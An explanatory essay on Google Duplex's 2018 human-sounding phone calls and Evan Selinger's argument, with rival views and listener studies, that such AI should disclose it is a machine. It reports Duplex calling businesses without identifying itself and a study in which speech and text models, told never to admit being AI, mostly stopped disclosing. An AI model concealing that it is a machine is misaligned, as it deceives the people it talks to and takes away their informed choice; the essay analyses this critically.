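# Evan Selinger on Google Duplex and whether human-sounding AI must say it is a machine

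## The Duplex demonstration and Google's promise to disclose

Google Duplex is a computer system that phones businesses for a user, for example to book a table or a haircut, and talks to whoever answers in a synthetic voice that is easy to mistake for a person's. Google first showed it on 8 May 2018 at I/O, its annual conference for software developers, where chief executive Sundar Pichai played two calls to the audience. The voice did not identify itself as a machine in either call, and neither person who answered seemed to suspect that it was one. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, was among the critics who argued that such a system must disclose what it is. Google promised within days that Duplex would do so, but what this meant in practice became clear only about a year later.

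Duplex is part of Google Assistant, the company's voice-operated helper for phones and speakers. Scott Huffman (2018), Google's vice-president of engineering for the Assistant, reported in *The future of the Google Assistant* that 60 per cent of small businesses that rely on bookings had no online booking system. The Assistant would therefore book online when possible and otherwise phone the business.

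### Two recorded calls

Pichai introduced the first call with an imagined request from a user who wants a haircut on Tuesday between 10 and noon. He told the audience they would hear "the Google Assistant actually calling a real salon", according to The Singju Post's transcript of the keynote.

The salon receptionist answered and asked how she could help. Duplex replied in a woman's voice, "Hi, I'm calling to book a woman's haircut for a client", added an "um", and asked for 3 May, according to Geoffrey Rockwell's transcript in *Ethics of Datafication*. When the receptionist asked for a second to look, Duplex said "Mm-hmm", and the audience of 7,000 laughed, the South China Morning Post reported. She asked what time, and Duplex asked for 12 pm. The salon had no opening then, so Duplex proposed any time between 10 and 12, the range the user had given. "Okay, we have a 10 o'clock," the receptionist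 said, as quoted in Scientific American. She booked the appointment for someone named Lisa at 10 a.m., according to Digital Trends.

The receptionist's only clue in the exchange about who was calling was the word "client". It was accurate, because the haircut was for someone else. But callers who have clients are normally people, so the word made the receptionist more likely to assume, wrongly, that the caller was human.

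The second call went less smoothly, which seems to be why Pichai chose it. This time a male-sounding voice tried to reserve a table for four at a restaurant. The woman who answered said she could not take a reservation for fewer than five, and Duplex adapted by asking follow-up questions, as Skift described in *Google Sees Robotic Restaurant Reservations in Our Future* (2018). Pichai singled out one of them, about the usual wait, as a sign that the Assistant understood context.

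These calls were recordings, though some later accounts describe them as live. Laurel Wamsley (2018), in *Google's New Voice Bot Sounds, Um, Maybe Too Real*, described Pichai "playing audio", and the date that Duplex requested from the salon was five days before the keynote. A reporter for the technology site CNET, whose account ran as CBS News' *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet*, heard similar recordings a few days before the conference, but Google declined to make a live call for him to listen to.

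The recordings also raised doubts. Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) complained that Google would not supply basic evidence for its claims. Axios reporters had called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one gave its name when it answered, which neither business in the demonstration did. The recordings also had no background noise, according to the Axios passage reprinted in Pixel Envy's *Basic Questions About Google Duplex*. An unnamed source told Mark Bergen, for *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* (2018), that Google had edited some recordings to protect the businesses' identity. That would explain the missing names, but not obviously the lack of background noise. Doubts about whether Duplex could hold such a conversation became much weaker in June, when reporters spoke to it themselves.

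### How Duplex worked

On the day of the keynote, Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) published a description of the system, *Google Duplex*. Their central design decision was to limit Duplex to "closed domain" conversations, types of call narrow enough for the engineers to explore thoroughly. Duplex could converse naturally only in these domains, and only after extensive training on each one. Google planned to test it on restaurant reservations, hair appointments and questions about holiday opening hours.

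Each time the person called spoke, speech-recognition software turned their words into text. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, took in that text along with features of the audio, the history of the conversation and the details of the request. The system used these to produce a reply as text, which a speech synthesiser read aloud. The history mattered because short phrases on the phone are ambiguous. "OK for 4" can mean four people or four o'clock, and the clue may be several sentences back. Google had trained the network on anonymised phone conversations. It trained a separate understanding model for each task, but used the same set of conversations for all of them.

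Google produced Duplex's voice by combining a method that joins stored units of sound with one that generates speech using neural networks (Google's Tacotron and WaveNet). The system added "um"s and "uh"s, or speech disfluencies, where it had to join very different units or needed time to compute. Leviathan and Matias explained them as a natural way to signal that Duplex was still processing, since people make the same noises while gathering their thoughts. They also reported that participants in user studies found conversations with disfluencies more familiar. An "um" from Duplex therefore did convey information, but a listener would take it as a sign of a person thinking.

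The engineers also adjusted Duplex's timing. People expect an immediate answer to "hello?", so for simple remarks Duplex switched to faster, less reliable models and sometimes did not wait for the main network. That brought the delay under a tenth of a second. The engineers found that adding a delay could help after a complicated sentence, because an instant reply sounded wrong.

Duplex also monitored its own progress and signalled a human operator when it could not complete a task, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment. When Google moved Duplex into a new domain, operators trained it by listening to its calls and correcting its behaviour in real time until it performed well enough to work unsupervised. Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex completed most of its tasks with no human involvement, but gave no figure.

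### From "transparency" to an opening line

The same post contained Google's first public position on disclosure, which was vague. The engineers wrote that transparency was "a key part" of a good experience and that Google wanted to be "clear about the intent of the call" while it experimented with the right approach. Huffman's post that day used nearly the same phrase. But a caller can make the intent of a call clear without disclosing that it is a machine, as Duplex did when it called the salon to book a haircut.

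Google's executives went a little further in interviews. Yossi Matias told CNET that the software would *likely* tell people they were talking to a digital assistant. Rishi Chandra, another vice-president, told Scientific American that Google would work on ways to "let the restaurant know" and wanted to be very transparent that the call came from Google. This too left open whether Google would say the caller was a machine, because a human employee can also call from Google.

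Google responded quickly to public criticism, issuing a statement on 10 May, though David Meyer, who wrote *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (2018), considered it belated. "We are designing this feature with disclosure built-in," a spokesperson told The Verge, as quoted in The Loop's *Google now says controversial AI voice calling system will identify itself* (2018), adding that Google would make sure "the system is appropriately identified". Blake Montgomery, in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, asked whether this meant disclosing that an AI was calling, that it might be recording the call, or something else. Google declined to say. A spokesperson told him that the company did not yet know how the disclosure would sound and would have to test how people responded.

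Google showed how Duplex would identify itself in late June, when it invited reporters to play restaurant staff at Thep Thai in New York and Oren's Hummus Shop in Mountain View, California. A Washington Post reporter, whose article ran in the Daily Herald as *Why Google's new AI assistant tells you it's a robot*, answered the phone at Oren's. A woman's voice said it was calling to make a reservation, then added, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." In a promotional video from the same month, Duplex began with "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant calling to make a reservation for a client" and continued, "This automated call will be recorded." If asked whether it was a robot, Duplex would reply, "I'm an automated system built by Google."

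This was real disclosure at the start of the call, but it was brief and easy to miss. When the Post reporter asked "What's that?" after the opening, Duplex did not pick up the question and went on to the booking. The reporter repeated it more loudly, and Duplex replied that it was making a reservation for a client for Monday the 2nd. Duplex would repeat the disclosure only if it recognised a question as being about robots or computers.

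The wording also combined two notices with different origins, one about the machine and one about the recording. Huffman and his colleague Nick Fox told the Post that they had decided on the notice about the machine after experts argued that people should have a right to consent before talking to a bot. They said they had not been considering the law. In Popular Science's *This is what it's like to speak with Google's reservation-making AI service*, Huffman said that Google would follow each state's law on recording, so in some places Duplex could record a call without announcing it.

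### Why keep the human voice?

Once Duplex announced itself, Google had to find a new reason for the disfluencies. The Post reporter suggested to Huffman that a deliberately robotic voice would be less deceptive and might get people to speak more carefully. Huffman said Google had tried a robotic voice and it had failed. "We got a lot of hangups," he told The Verge, in an interview that David Pogue quoted in Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, and many calls ended with the task incomplete. These were early trials; TechRadar's *I tried to fool Google Duplex, Google's mind-blowing AI booking assistant* described a landline receiver resting on a MacBook.

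Huffman had more than one explanation for the hang-ups. He told KQED, for *Google's New Phone Assistant Sounds Eerily Human. Is That a Good Thing?*, that the person taking the booking can tell from a human-sounding voice that the call is not a scam. He also argued that disfluencies make speech more polite. In an example from Engadget's *I took a phone call from the Google Assistant* (2018), "Um, actually, it's for five" corrects a mistake more gently than "No, five people". He told Popular Science, "We're not trying to impersonate people with this," and told the Post that Google could "sound robotic and expect to be treated like a robot", or it could disclose and still fit into people's work.

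The hang-ups are believable, since anyone who has had a robocall knows the urge to hang up. But Google published no numbers from the trials, and as Huffman described them, they compared a robotic voice with a human-like one. They didn't test whether a human-like voice does worse when it says it is a machine. The trials are therefore some evidence for using a human-like voice, but none for leaving out the disclosure, as in the salon call. The June results don't settle what Duplex would lose by disclosing either. Google said about four in five calls succeeded, but the businesses in that phase of testing had agreed to take part and knew what might be calling.

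Disclosure did not remove the awkwardness either. The Engadget reporter, who knew from the start that she was talking to a machine, found the realistic voice distracting and wondered what the politeness was for. A colleague confused Duplex by asking about tiramisu in a fake accent. It said that it had to call in its manager, an odd excuse for an automated system, and a human operator took over.

### What businesses heard

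Public use of Duplex began in November 2018, when a small group of Google Pixel owners in New York, Atlanta, Phoenix and San Francisco could use it to book restaurants. VentureBeat filmed one of the first calls, to Cafe Prague in San Francisco. Duplex opened with "Hi, I'm calling to make a reservation for a client" and then said "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded." The introduction no longer included the word "automated". BGR's *Google Duplex Phone Calls Aren't Doing A Good Job* quotes The Verge's objection that Duplex never identified itself as an AI. Google appeared to have weakened its promise within five months.

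Google explained to VentureBeat that a person had spoken throughout the call. Some Duplex calls were automated and announced it, while human operators made others to provide a baseline for comparison and mentioned only Google and the recording. By then the trade site Voicebot had published a line-by-line analysis, *Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation* (2018). Voicebot knew Duplex well but mistook the caller for software, and it praised how natural the machine sounded, noting its full sentences and its "Bye-bye".

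By Google's account, it had kept its promise, because no machine had posed as a human. But the rule worked only for people who knew it. A restaurant host who hears that a call is "from Google" has no way to know that leaving out the word "automated" means the caller is a person.

Fortune (2019) reported that Google extended the service to 43 US states in March 2019 and that businesses could opt out of the calls. In May, The New York Times tested it with more than a dozen restaurants. Four bookings went through, and human callers made three of them from start to finish, according to Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019). One caller was a man with an Irish accent who rang a Thai restaurant in Albany, California. When someone asked whether he was a robot, he laughed and said "No, I'm not a robot", according to Voicebot's *Google Duplex is Using Humans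 to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019).

Google told the Times that about 25 per cent of calls began with a human, and that a human stepped in at some point in about 15 per cent of the rest, so roughly 64 per cent of calls involved no human on Google's side. The Times result looks much worse, but it rests on only four bookings. If a quarter of calls start with a human, three or more in a set of four would do so by chance about one time in twenty. The choice of restaurants may also have mattered, because Google said it used people when it did not know whether a restaurant took reservations, or when a request looked like spam or a prank.

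The one fully automated booking in the Times test went very well. "It's like a real person talking," said the waiter who took it. That month a reporter for The Verge spoke to Bee Thanaraksalakul, a waitress at a Thai restaurant in Queens, New York, who had answered a Duplex call during a crowded Monday lunch. The caller ID showed "Google Assistant", but she had not looked at it and could not remember whether the caller had mentioned a recording. She said she would never have guessed she was talking to an AI if the reporter had not told her about Duplex.

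## Selinger's argument that the machine must identify itself

Nothing suggests that the Duplex call harmed Thanaraksalakul. If Google still owed her an explanation of what was calling, the reason must be something other than harm. Selinger's work on human-like machines offers such a reason. According to RIT's profile, he researches privacy and the ethics of technology, including AI. He also writes often for newspapers and magazines, and works with legal and advocacy organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

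The argument below draws on work Selinger published between 2018 and 2025, not on a commentary about Duplex. The main source is *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (2025), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association. It does not mention Duplex, and its examples are mostly chatbots that people choose to use, so some of its points apply to a phone call to a salon better than others.

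### The argument in steps

Selinger does not set his argument out formally. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises:

Premise 1: People tend to treat a machine that looks, sounds or acts human as if it were a person, mostly without deciding to.

Premise 2: This tendency produces trust that the machine may not deserve, and companies can produce more of it by adding human-like features.

Premise 3: People can meaningfully consent to dealing with such a machine only if they know the most important facts about it, including that it is a machine.

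Premise 4: A company that makes a machine more human-like than its job requires should have to justify doing so.

Selinger concludes that a machine that people could mistake for a person should say what it is, and that its designers should keep its human-like features to a minimum.

Selinger attributes the habit of treating machines as people to evolution, social norms and design, and gives the example of someone who thanks Siri. He argues that human-like design works commercially because it creates feelings of trust, and people who treat those feelings as facts keep coming back. The premise about consent needs the most reconstruction, because Selinger wrote that it can be much harder to consent meaningfully to human-like AI than to fiction but did not derive a duty to disclose from this. He did call for disclosure, but in more guarded terms than the conclusion above, saying that bots should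 say they are not human "when appropriate".

He made the point about consent in reply to the objection that people will eventually learn to live with human-like AI, as they did with novels and films. Selinger thinks the comparison fails. Someone who picks a horror film knows that the monster may cause nightmares but cannot attack. The content of a film or play is also fixed, so whether Hamlet avenges his father does not depend on who is watching, whereas a bot adapts to the person using it. A conversation with a bot can also always continue, unlike a film.

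Most of this hardly applies to the salon call. Duplex had no personal information about the receptionist, adapted only to what she said about free appointments, and hung up once it had booked one. But unlike a filmgoer who buys a ticket or a ChatGPT user who opens an app, the receptionist did not know what she was getting into when she answered the phone. In this respect, the case for disclosure is stronger for the salon call than for the chatbots Selinger was writing about, whose users generally know that they are talking to software.

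### Why a harmless booking is not an excuse

The harms in Selinger's essay are serious, but they don't fit a call to book a haircut well, because a receptionist is unlikely to become attached to the caller. He considers manipulation and coercion the greatest risks, because people who believe that a bot cares about them will trust it when they shouldn't. He cites Megan Garcia's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, in which she alleges that one of its bots manipulated her teenage son into thinking it loved him before he died by suicide. He also draws on a list of risks compiled by researchers at Google's own AI laboratory, DeepMind, which includes lost privacy, overreliance and a false sense of responsibility towards AI.

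These harms alone, then, give little reason to object to Duplex. The premise about consent requires only that the receptionist lost a choice. If she had known that a machine was calling, she might have hung up or spoken more simply, though she would probably have carried on, since the salon wanted the booking. Google made the choice for her by not telling her the one fact she needed to make it. The wrong is small in a single call, but it grows with the number of businesses a company phones.

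Selinger's precautionary approach is another reason not to exempt harmless calls. He would require developers to defend each human-like feature beyond a minimal baseline, partly to stop such features from accumulating. As evidence that they do accumulate, he compares two answers from ChatGPT. Around 2023, it told him that an AI language model could not form friendships. In 2025, he asked Juniper, one of its preset voices, whether they were friends, and it replied, "Of course we are!"

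Two answers are weak evidence of a trend, and Duplex is a poor example of one, since Google added a disclosure within weeks of the demonstration. A more practical problem with exempting harmless calls is that somebody has to decide which calls are harmless. Without disclosure, the company making the calls would decide, and the people it called could hardly object because they would not know they were talking to a machine.

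### What disclosure can repair

Selinger compares disclosure to the warning on a car's side mirror that objects are closer than they appear. The image is still distorted, but the driver knows to correct for it. Similarly, Duplex sounds just as human when it says it is a machine, and the person it calls has to correct for that herself.

A fluent voice suggests to a receptionist that the caller can understand whatever she says, but Duplex sometimes missed a simple question. If she knows she is talking to a machine, she can repeat herself without wondering whether the caller is being rude. The wording of the disclosure also matters. In an NPR interview published by WOSU (2018), a guest suggested that a bot could introduce itself as a named person's "automated assistant", which would have told the receptionist both that a machine was calling and on whose behalf.

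However, knowing that something is a machine does not always change how people react to it. Some people thank Siri even though they know it is software. As an experiment, Selinger told ChatGPT that he was excited about starting a company to sell excrement on a stick, and it replied that the idea "might be brilliant". This is weaker evidence of manipulation than he suggests, because ChatGPT called the idea a metaphor and recommended a line of satirical products, as one might to someone who was joking. But it still flattered him, even though he knew it was a machine. Selinger also wants to limit human-like design, partly because disclosure does not prevent such flattery.

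Selinger wants AI systems to have only the human-like qualities that are "absolutely necessary" for their core functions, though he accepts that an off-puttingly robotic ChatGPT would defeat its own purpose. Google made the same kind of argument for Duplex's voice when it said that people hung up on a robotic one. If the hang-ups were as common as Huffman said, a natural voice probably passes Selinger's test.

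The "um"s are harder to justify. Google's evidence was that they made conversations feel more familiar, which doesn't show that they were necessary. To meet Selinger's standard, Google would have had to show that a natural voice that says "um" completes more bookings than an equally natural one that doesn't.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Selinger had worked with the privacy lawyer Brenda Leong on design questions like whether the "um"s are themselves deceptive. Wendy Grossman heard about a draft of their paper at a privacy law conference and described it in Pelican Crossing's *Block that metaphor* (2018), about a month after the Duplex keynote. The finished paper, *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), is about dishonest anthropomorphism, which is human-like design that misleads people about what a machine is or does. It is meant to help engineers and regulators protect consumers from such design.

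Leong and Selinger started from the principle of honest anthropomorphism, which comes from "Averting Robot Eyes", a law review article by Margot Kaminski, Matthew Rueben, William Smart and Cindy Grimm on the privacy problems of household robots. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021) retells the article's example of a violation, in which a robot appears to cover its eyes but keeps watching through a camera in its neck. People take covered eyes as a sign that nobody is looking, so they may do things in front of the robot that they would otherwise do in private. An honest design would either stop recording when the robot covers its eyes or leave out the gesture.

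"Averting Robot Eyes" divides the privacy problems of robots into three groups, which Grossman summarises. The first is data privacy, which concerns what a robot collects. A robot that moves around a home can gather much more than a smart speaker on a shelf. The second is boundary management, or people's control over who can see and hear them. People close doors and lower their voices according to what they think others can perceive, and this fails if a robot has abilities they don't suspect, such as thermal sensors that see through walls. The third is social expectations. People apply to robots what they have learned about other people, and a designer can exploit this to get them to reveal more than they would if they understood the situation.

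Leong and Selinger combined boundary management theory with philosophical work on prediction and perception to produce a taxonomy of the fundamental types of dishonest anthropomorphism and the harms they can cause. They tested it on a series of ethical questions and proposals. Later work on dialogue systems gives examples of such harms. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, citing Leong and Selinger and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, lists becoming invested in a machine's well-being, trusting it to an unhealthy degree and falling for deceptive persuasion. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) describes machines that exploit instinctive reactions to build false trust.

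These ideas were developed with robots in mind, so applying them to the salon call requires inference. Boundary management is more relevant to the call than it first appears. The receptionist heard one voice and had every reason to think that one person was listening. In fact, the call was recorded, and on some Duplex calls a human operator was also listening. As far as the recording shows, she said nothing sensitive. But people who answer phones at work sometimes complain about the boss or mention another customer, and they judge whether that is safe by who seems to be on the line.

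Duplex's "um" is only partly like the robot covering its eyes in the scenario. The robot's gesture is false because the robot is still watching. The "um" often accurately signaled a delay and was misleading only about who was delayed. Likewise, when Duplex said "mm-hmm," it was waiting while the receptionist checked, though nobody was waiting in the way she would have imagined.

Because of this difference, disclosure does more for people Duplex calls than for the owner of a household robot. The owner already knows it is a robot, so announcing that would not help with the hidden camera; the owner needs to know what the robot can see. When Duplex says it is a machine, it removes most of the false impression, and the person called can then recognize a later "um" as a machine's mannerism. Honest anthropomorphism therefore requires more than a disclosure duty does. A caller that says "I'm an automated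 system" can still violate it, for instance by not revealing that an operator is listening.

Grossman reported that someone at the conference suggested the paper should focus on abuse rather than dishonesty, and that there are already laws against unfair and deceptive practices. She added that all user design tries to nudge people towards some behaviours and away from others, so it is difficult to say where objectionable nudging begins. If the standard is abuse, Google did little wrong in the salon call, because the salon got a customer and Duplex used the receptionist's trust only to make a real booking. The call still fails a standard of honesty, even though it went well, and Selinger's argument needs this stricter standard. The best reason for adopting it is that the person called can rarely tell whether a caller is abusing her trust, but she can hear a machine follow a rule that it must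 identify itself.

### When people sound like machines

Selinger was also concerned with what technology does to people, whether or not it deceives them. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), he and the legal scholar Brett Frischmann wrote about techno-social engineering, their term for the way technologies and social forces together shape how people think and act. One of their examples is the online contract, which is designed so that reading it is pointless and clicking "I agree" is easy. After enough repetitions people click automatically, even though nobody has lied to them.

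To detect such effects, Frischmann and Selinger reversed the Turing test. In Alan Turing's original version, from 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. Frischmann and Selinger looked at the human side instead. A press item listed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society phrased the question as "are humans becoming more robotic?" They returned to the idea in *Reversing Turing* (2020), which proposed a test of whether technology is eroding fundamental human attributes.

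The salon call resembled the original test, except that the receptionist did not know she was the judge, which disclosure would have fixed. The reversed test raises a different problem, because Duplex worked only where the human half of the conversation was already predictable. The receptionist would have said much the same to any caller, so Duplex did not make her lines predictable. It could have that effect over time if businesses that get many automated calls learn to answer in the short, fixed phrases the software handles best. There is no evidence that this has happened, and a single recording could not provide it, because showing erosion requires a comparison with how people behaved before.

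Disclosure would do little to prevent such a change and might encourage it. If people speak more carefully to a machine, as the Post reporter suggested, their speech is likely to become plainer and more clipped. Disclosure also does nothing about the user, who already knows that they have handed the conversation over to software. Judging by the titles in RIT's list of his essays, Selinger's recent journalism addresses both the machines, in "How to stop believable bots from duping us all" (November 2024), and the people who use them, in "Don't take advice from AI. Use it to brainstorm instead" (January 2026).

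In the filmed Duplex call to Cafe Prague, Voicebot mistook a human operator for software. This accident is the closest thing to a reversed Turing test in the history of Duplex. Voicebot's writers were expecting a machine, which makes the mistake easier to understand, and the mistake doesn't show how the operator talked outside work. But a person following a booking routine had become hard to tell from the program that followed the same routine. A rule requiring machines to identify themselves would not have applied to that call.

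## Other ethicists, the objections, and what experiments show

Selinger was one of many people who objected to Google's salon call, but the critics wanted different things. Some would have been satisfied with one sentence at the start of the call saying that the caller was a machine. Others had worries that no announcement could resolve, and at least one columnist expected the fuss to pass.

### What the critics wanted

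Zeynep Tufekci, who studies the social effects of technology at the University of North Carolina, responded within a day. In tweets that Wamsley quoted, she called the demonstration "horrifying" and a deliberate deception, and objected to both the "um"s and the missing disclosure. She also argued more broadly that as machines get better at doing human things, people need "reliable signals" of which is which. One company can't provide those signals alone, because people can infer that a caller who doesn't mention being a machine is human only if nearly all machines identify themselves.

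The entrepreneur and writer Anil Dash argued that people should deal with technology only if they have given informed consent. He said Duplex failed this test "by design" and called the flaw unfixable. Selinger's premise about consent supports this verdict on the salon call. But Google fixed much of the flaw when it added an opening line that identified Duplex as automated, because anyone who minded could then hang up. The receptionist still has to answer before she can refuse, but that is true of any call.

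Hussein Abbass, an AI researcher at UNSW Canberra, asked for this kind of opening in *Google's Duplex should come with a caveat, says artificial intelligence expert* (2018), saying that once Duplex identifies itself, the person can decide whether to go on. Thomas King, a researcher in digital ethics at Oxford, also wanted Duplex to identify itself. An opening line would not fully satisfy Abbass, who also wanted Google to get explicit consent from the people whose voices it collects to train the system, covering what it later does with the data.

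The technology ethicist David Ryan Polgar did not object to automated bookings. He told Tom's Guide, for *Leading Ethicist Says Google Duplex Will Make Us Less Human*, that they were "perfectly fine, as long as both sides are knowledgeable about it". But he thought people who hand over conversations they would rather avoid might become worse at talking to others and start to see service workers as less human. "Are we botifying as humans?" he asked. This is close to Frischmann and Selinger's worry about people who behave like machines, and disclosure does not address it. It is also hard to see how having a machine book a haircut leads to a loss of intimacy, and one reader commented that they were not looking to get intimate with the receptionist at their auto body shop.

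In Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People*, the technology columnist David Pogue predicted that the alarm would pass, as it had with cars and microwave ovens, and that receptionists would get used to Duplex as everyone had got used to Siri. He also called the fear of scams overblown, because Google had to program Duplex separately for each kind of call and it could not even phone a dentist. That argument relied on the limits of the 2018 software and no longer holds. His prediction about receptionists may well be right, but it depends on disclosure, because they can only get used to calls from a machine if they know a machine is calling.

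### Should a machine have to say so only when asked?

Seven Stanford academics proposed a different rule in *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (Stanford HAI, 2021). A shibboleth is a word or custom that gives away which group someone belongs to. Under their rule, an autonomous AI would have to identify itself whenever a person or another machine asked, using a cryptographic token, a piece of data meant to be hard to forge. The token would also identify the product. If the system could learn, the token would include a fingerprint of its ownership and training history, so that people could trace who was responsible for what it did.

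Unlike an opening line, this lets a person ask at any point in the call, including after missing the introduction, and the token carries more information than "I'm an automated system". But a receptionist on a landline has no obvious way to request a token or read one. More importantly, she has to think of asking. Nothing in the salon call made the receptionist suspicious, so Duplex could have booked the same haircut in the same way without breaking this rule. The Stanford group left open whether some machines should identify themselves without being asked, and also asked whether some should be allowed to stay silent, such as a crisis counsellor that works only if callers believe it is human.

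Even people who suspect they are talking to an AI often don't ask. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, gave 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31 per cent of the replies asked directly. Another 18 per cent asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), about 11 per cent set a test, and 37 per cent did not clearly probe. Direct questions were most common in commercial settings, which suggests that salon staff might ask. But the participants, unlike the receptionist who took Duplex's call, had been told that there was something to find out.

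Asking doesn't guarantee an answer either. The same researchers put direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models, which played roles such as a bank's customer-service agent. Depending on the model, text systems disclosed that they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, and speech systems between 10 and 57 per cent. When the researchers also told the best performers never to say that they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 per cent. A company can therefore make disclosure much less likely with a single instruction, which is a good argument for a token that the surrounding software produces regardless of the model's output.

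The Stanford group's main example is mistaken. They wrote that Duplex had claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot in The New York Times's tests, but the man who laughed and said he wasn't a robot was a human operator telling the truth. A token would have exposed a machine that told the same story, but the lack of one would have proved the man human only if people could trust every machine to comply. For a call like the salon's, an opening line is the better basic rule, and identification on request is a useful addition for someone who misses that line.

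### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Tufekci called the salon call a deception, and Selinger and Leong's idea of dishonest anthropomorphism points the same way. The philosopher John Danaher thinks this kind of criticism runs different things together. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defines robotic deception by three conditions. The robot uses a signal, it does so in a way that violates what people normally expect of that signal, and this serves some further end of the robot's or of someone behind it. He then divides deception by what the signal is about:

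- **External state deception** misleads people about the world outside the robot. A medical robot that exaggerates a patient's illness to sell treatment is an example.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have, as when a robot looks away but keeps filming.

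Danaher defines robots as having bodies, so applying his theory to a voice on the phone stretches it a little. The salon call does not seem to involve external state deception, because Duplex asked for a haircut appointment and was calling to book one. The voice and the "um"s are superficial signals that suggested a person pausing to think. The recording and any operator listening in belong under hidden states.

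Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception, based on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Nobody can look directly into another mind, so people judge even their partners' feelings from behaviour. If a robot's behaviour is as consistent and complete as a person's, he thinks, people are justified in treating the feeling or intention as real. On this view, a robot whose friendly behaviour is patchy has an incomplete capacity rather than a fake one.

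This is a reasonable defence of the "um"s, which often did signal a delay. It works less well for the salon call as a whole, because ethical behaviourism is a theory about minds and the receptionist was mistaken about whether a human had phoned her. Someone can accept everything Danaher says about simulated feelings and still think Duplex gave her a false belief about a matter of fact.

Danaher's distinction is also hard to apply to that fact. With the household robot, one kind of deception can occur without the other, since its eyes might really see while a second camera films in secret. But "Duplex seemed to be human" and "Duplex concealed that it was a machine" describe the same thing. Danaher excuses the first and condemns the second, so the verdict depends on which description is used.

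Danaher reserves his strongest criticism for hidden state deception within what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls thick relations, such as friendship and family, where people owe each other loyalty. For example, a companion robot that spies on its owner betrays her. A market exchange is a thin relation with much weaker duties, and a short call about a haircut is about the thinnest kind. If Duplex had a thick relation with anyone, it would be with the user. Danaher even expects people to want their robots to deceive outsiders for them sometimes, as a father might cover for his son. The receptionist is an outsider in this sense, so a theory based on betrayal gives her little protection.

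Danaher names Leong and Selinger among those who fail to distinguish superficial from hidden deception. If he is right, they should not call a machine dishonest for saying "um" when it has disclosed that it is a machine, and should keep that charge for secret recording or listening. Selinger would then lose one reason for wanting human-like features kept to a minimum. He also argues that such features make people trust a machine more than it deserves. That could be true even of honest machines, and experiments can test whether people respond this way.

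### Can people hear the difference?

A few months after the demonstration, Aubrey O'Neal tested Duplex's voice for a master's thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, *Is Google Duplex Too Human?* (2018). O'Neal recruited 470 people online and kept the 405 who passed attention checks. Each heard three versions of the same restaurant booking, in random order, with a different caller in each: a human actor, Duplex in Google's own recording, or the ordinary Google Assistant voice. Participants guessed whether each caller was human and ranked the three, then ranked them again after O'Neal told them what they had heard.

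| Caller | Judged human | Preference score before being told | Preference score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human actor | 79.5% | 220.2 | 239.1 |
| Google Duplex | 81.7% | 210.1 | 189.1 |
| Google Assistant | 4.4% | 27.9 | 31.9 |

Listeners took Duplex for a human slightly more often than they did the human actor, whom one in five thought was a machine. When people knew which was which, Duplex's score fell by a tenth and the actor's rose, and both changes were statistically significant. O'Neal concluded that voice assistants should disclose what they are, to avoid losing users who feel tricked. The changes might instead mean only that people prefer humans to machines when they can tell them apart. Either way, Duplex still scored far higher than the robotic voice, which supports Google's decision to keep a natural one.

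The participants were less united about disclosure than the ethicists, and reached no general agreement on whether such products should carry disclaimers. In their written answers, 70 per cent expressed some concern about machines that mimic the human voice, and 30 per cent raised moral concerns about trust and transparency. When asked how to reduce the risks, 22.5 per cent suggested some form of transparency. Many of them answered just after learning that a machine had fooled them, which probably made transparency more prominent in their minds.

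O'Neal used a recording that Google had chosen to show off Duplex, so the result might have made the system seem more convincing than it usually was. In a newer study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people in an online game, with fake clips from 138 speech systems. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked and learned after each guess whether they had been right. They spotted 71.2 per cent of the fakes, about the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 61.3 per cent of those from commercial services, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

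Other studies have also found that people are poor at recognising AI-generated voices. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues in 2025 correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged recordings of scam calls and did worse than chance. That sample is too small to show that people in general do worse than chance, but it gives no sign that they do much better.

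All these listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake. A receptionist with a customer at the desk has less reason to suspect a fake voice and less time to think about it, so relying on her to notice one is a poor substitute for disclosure.

Müller and Choong's most surprising result is that players recognised 64.1 per cent of real voices as real, down from 72.7 per cent in 2021. People seem to be getting more suspicious of everyone without getting better at catching machines. This suspicion hurts human callers, who would benefit if machines identified themselves. Fraudsters would ignore a disclosure rule, so a caller who says nothing could still be a human or a machine.

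### Does disclosure defeat the purpose?

Danaher mentions two robot ethicists, Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who accept deception by robots when it serves a greater good, including smoother social life. This is probably the best philosophical defence of the salon call, but it works only if disclosure does real damage. Google reported that people hung up on a robotic voice, which doesn't show that disclosure itself does such damage.

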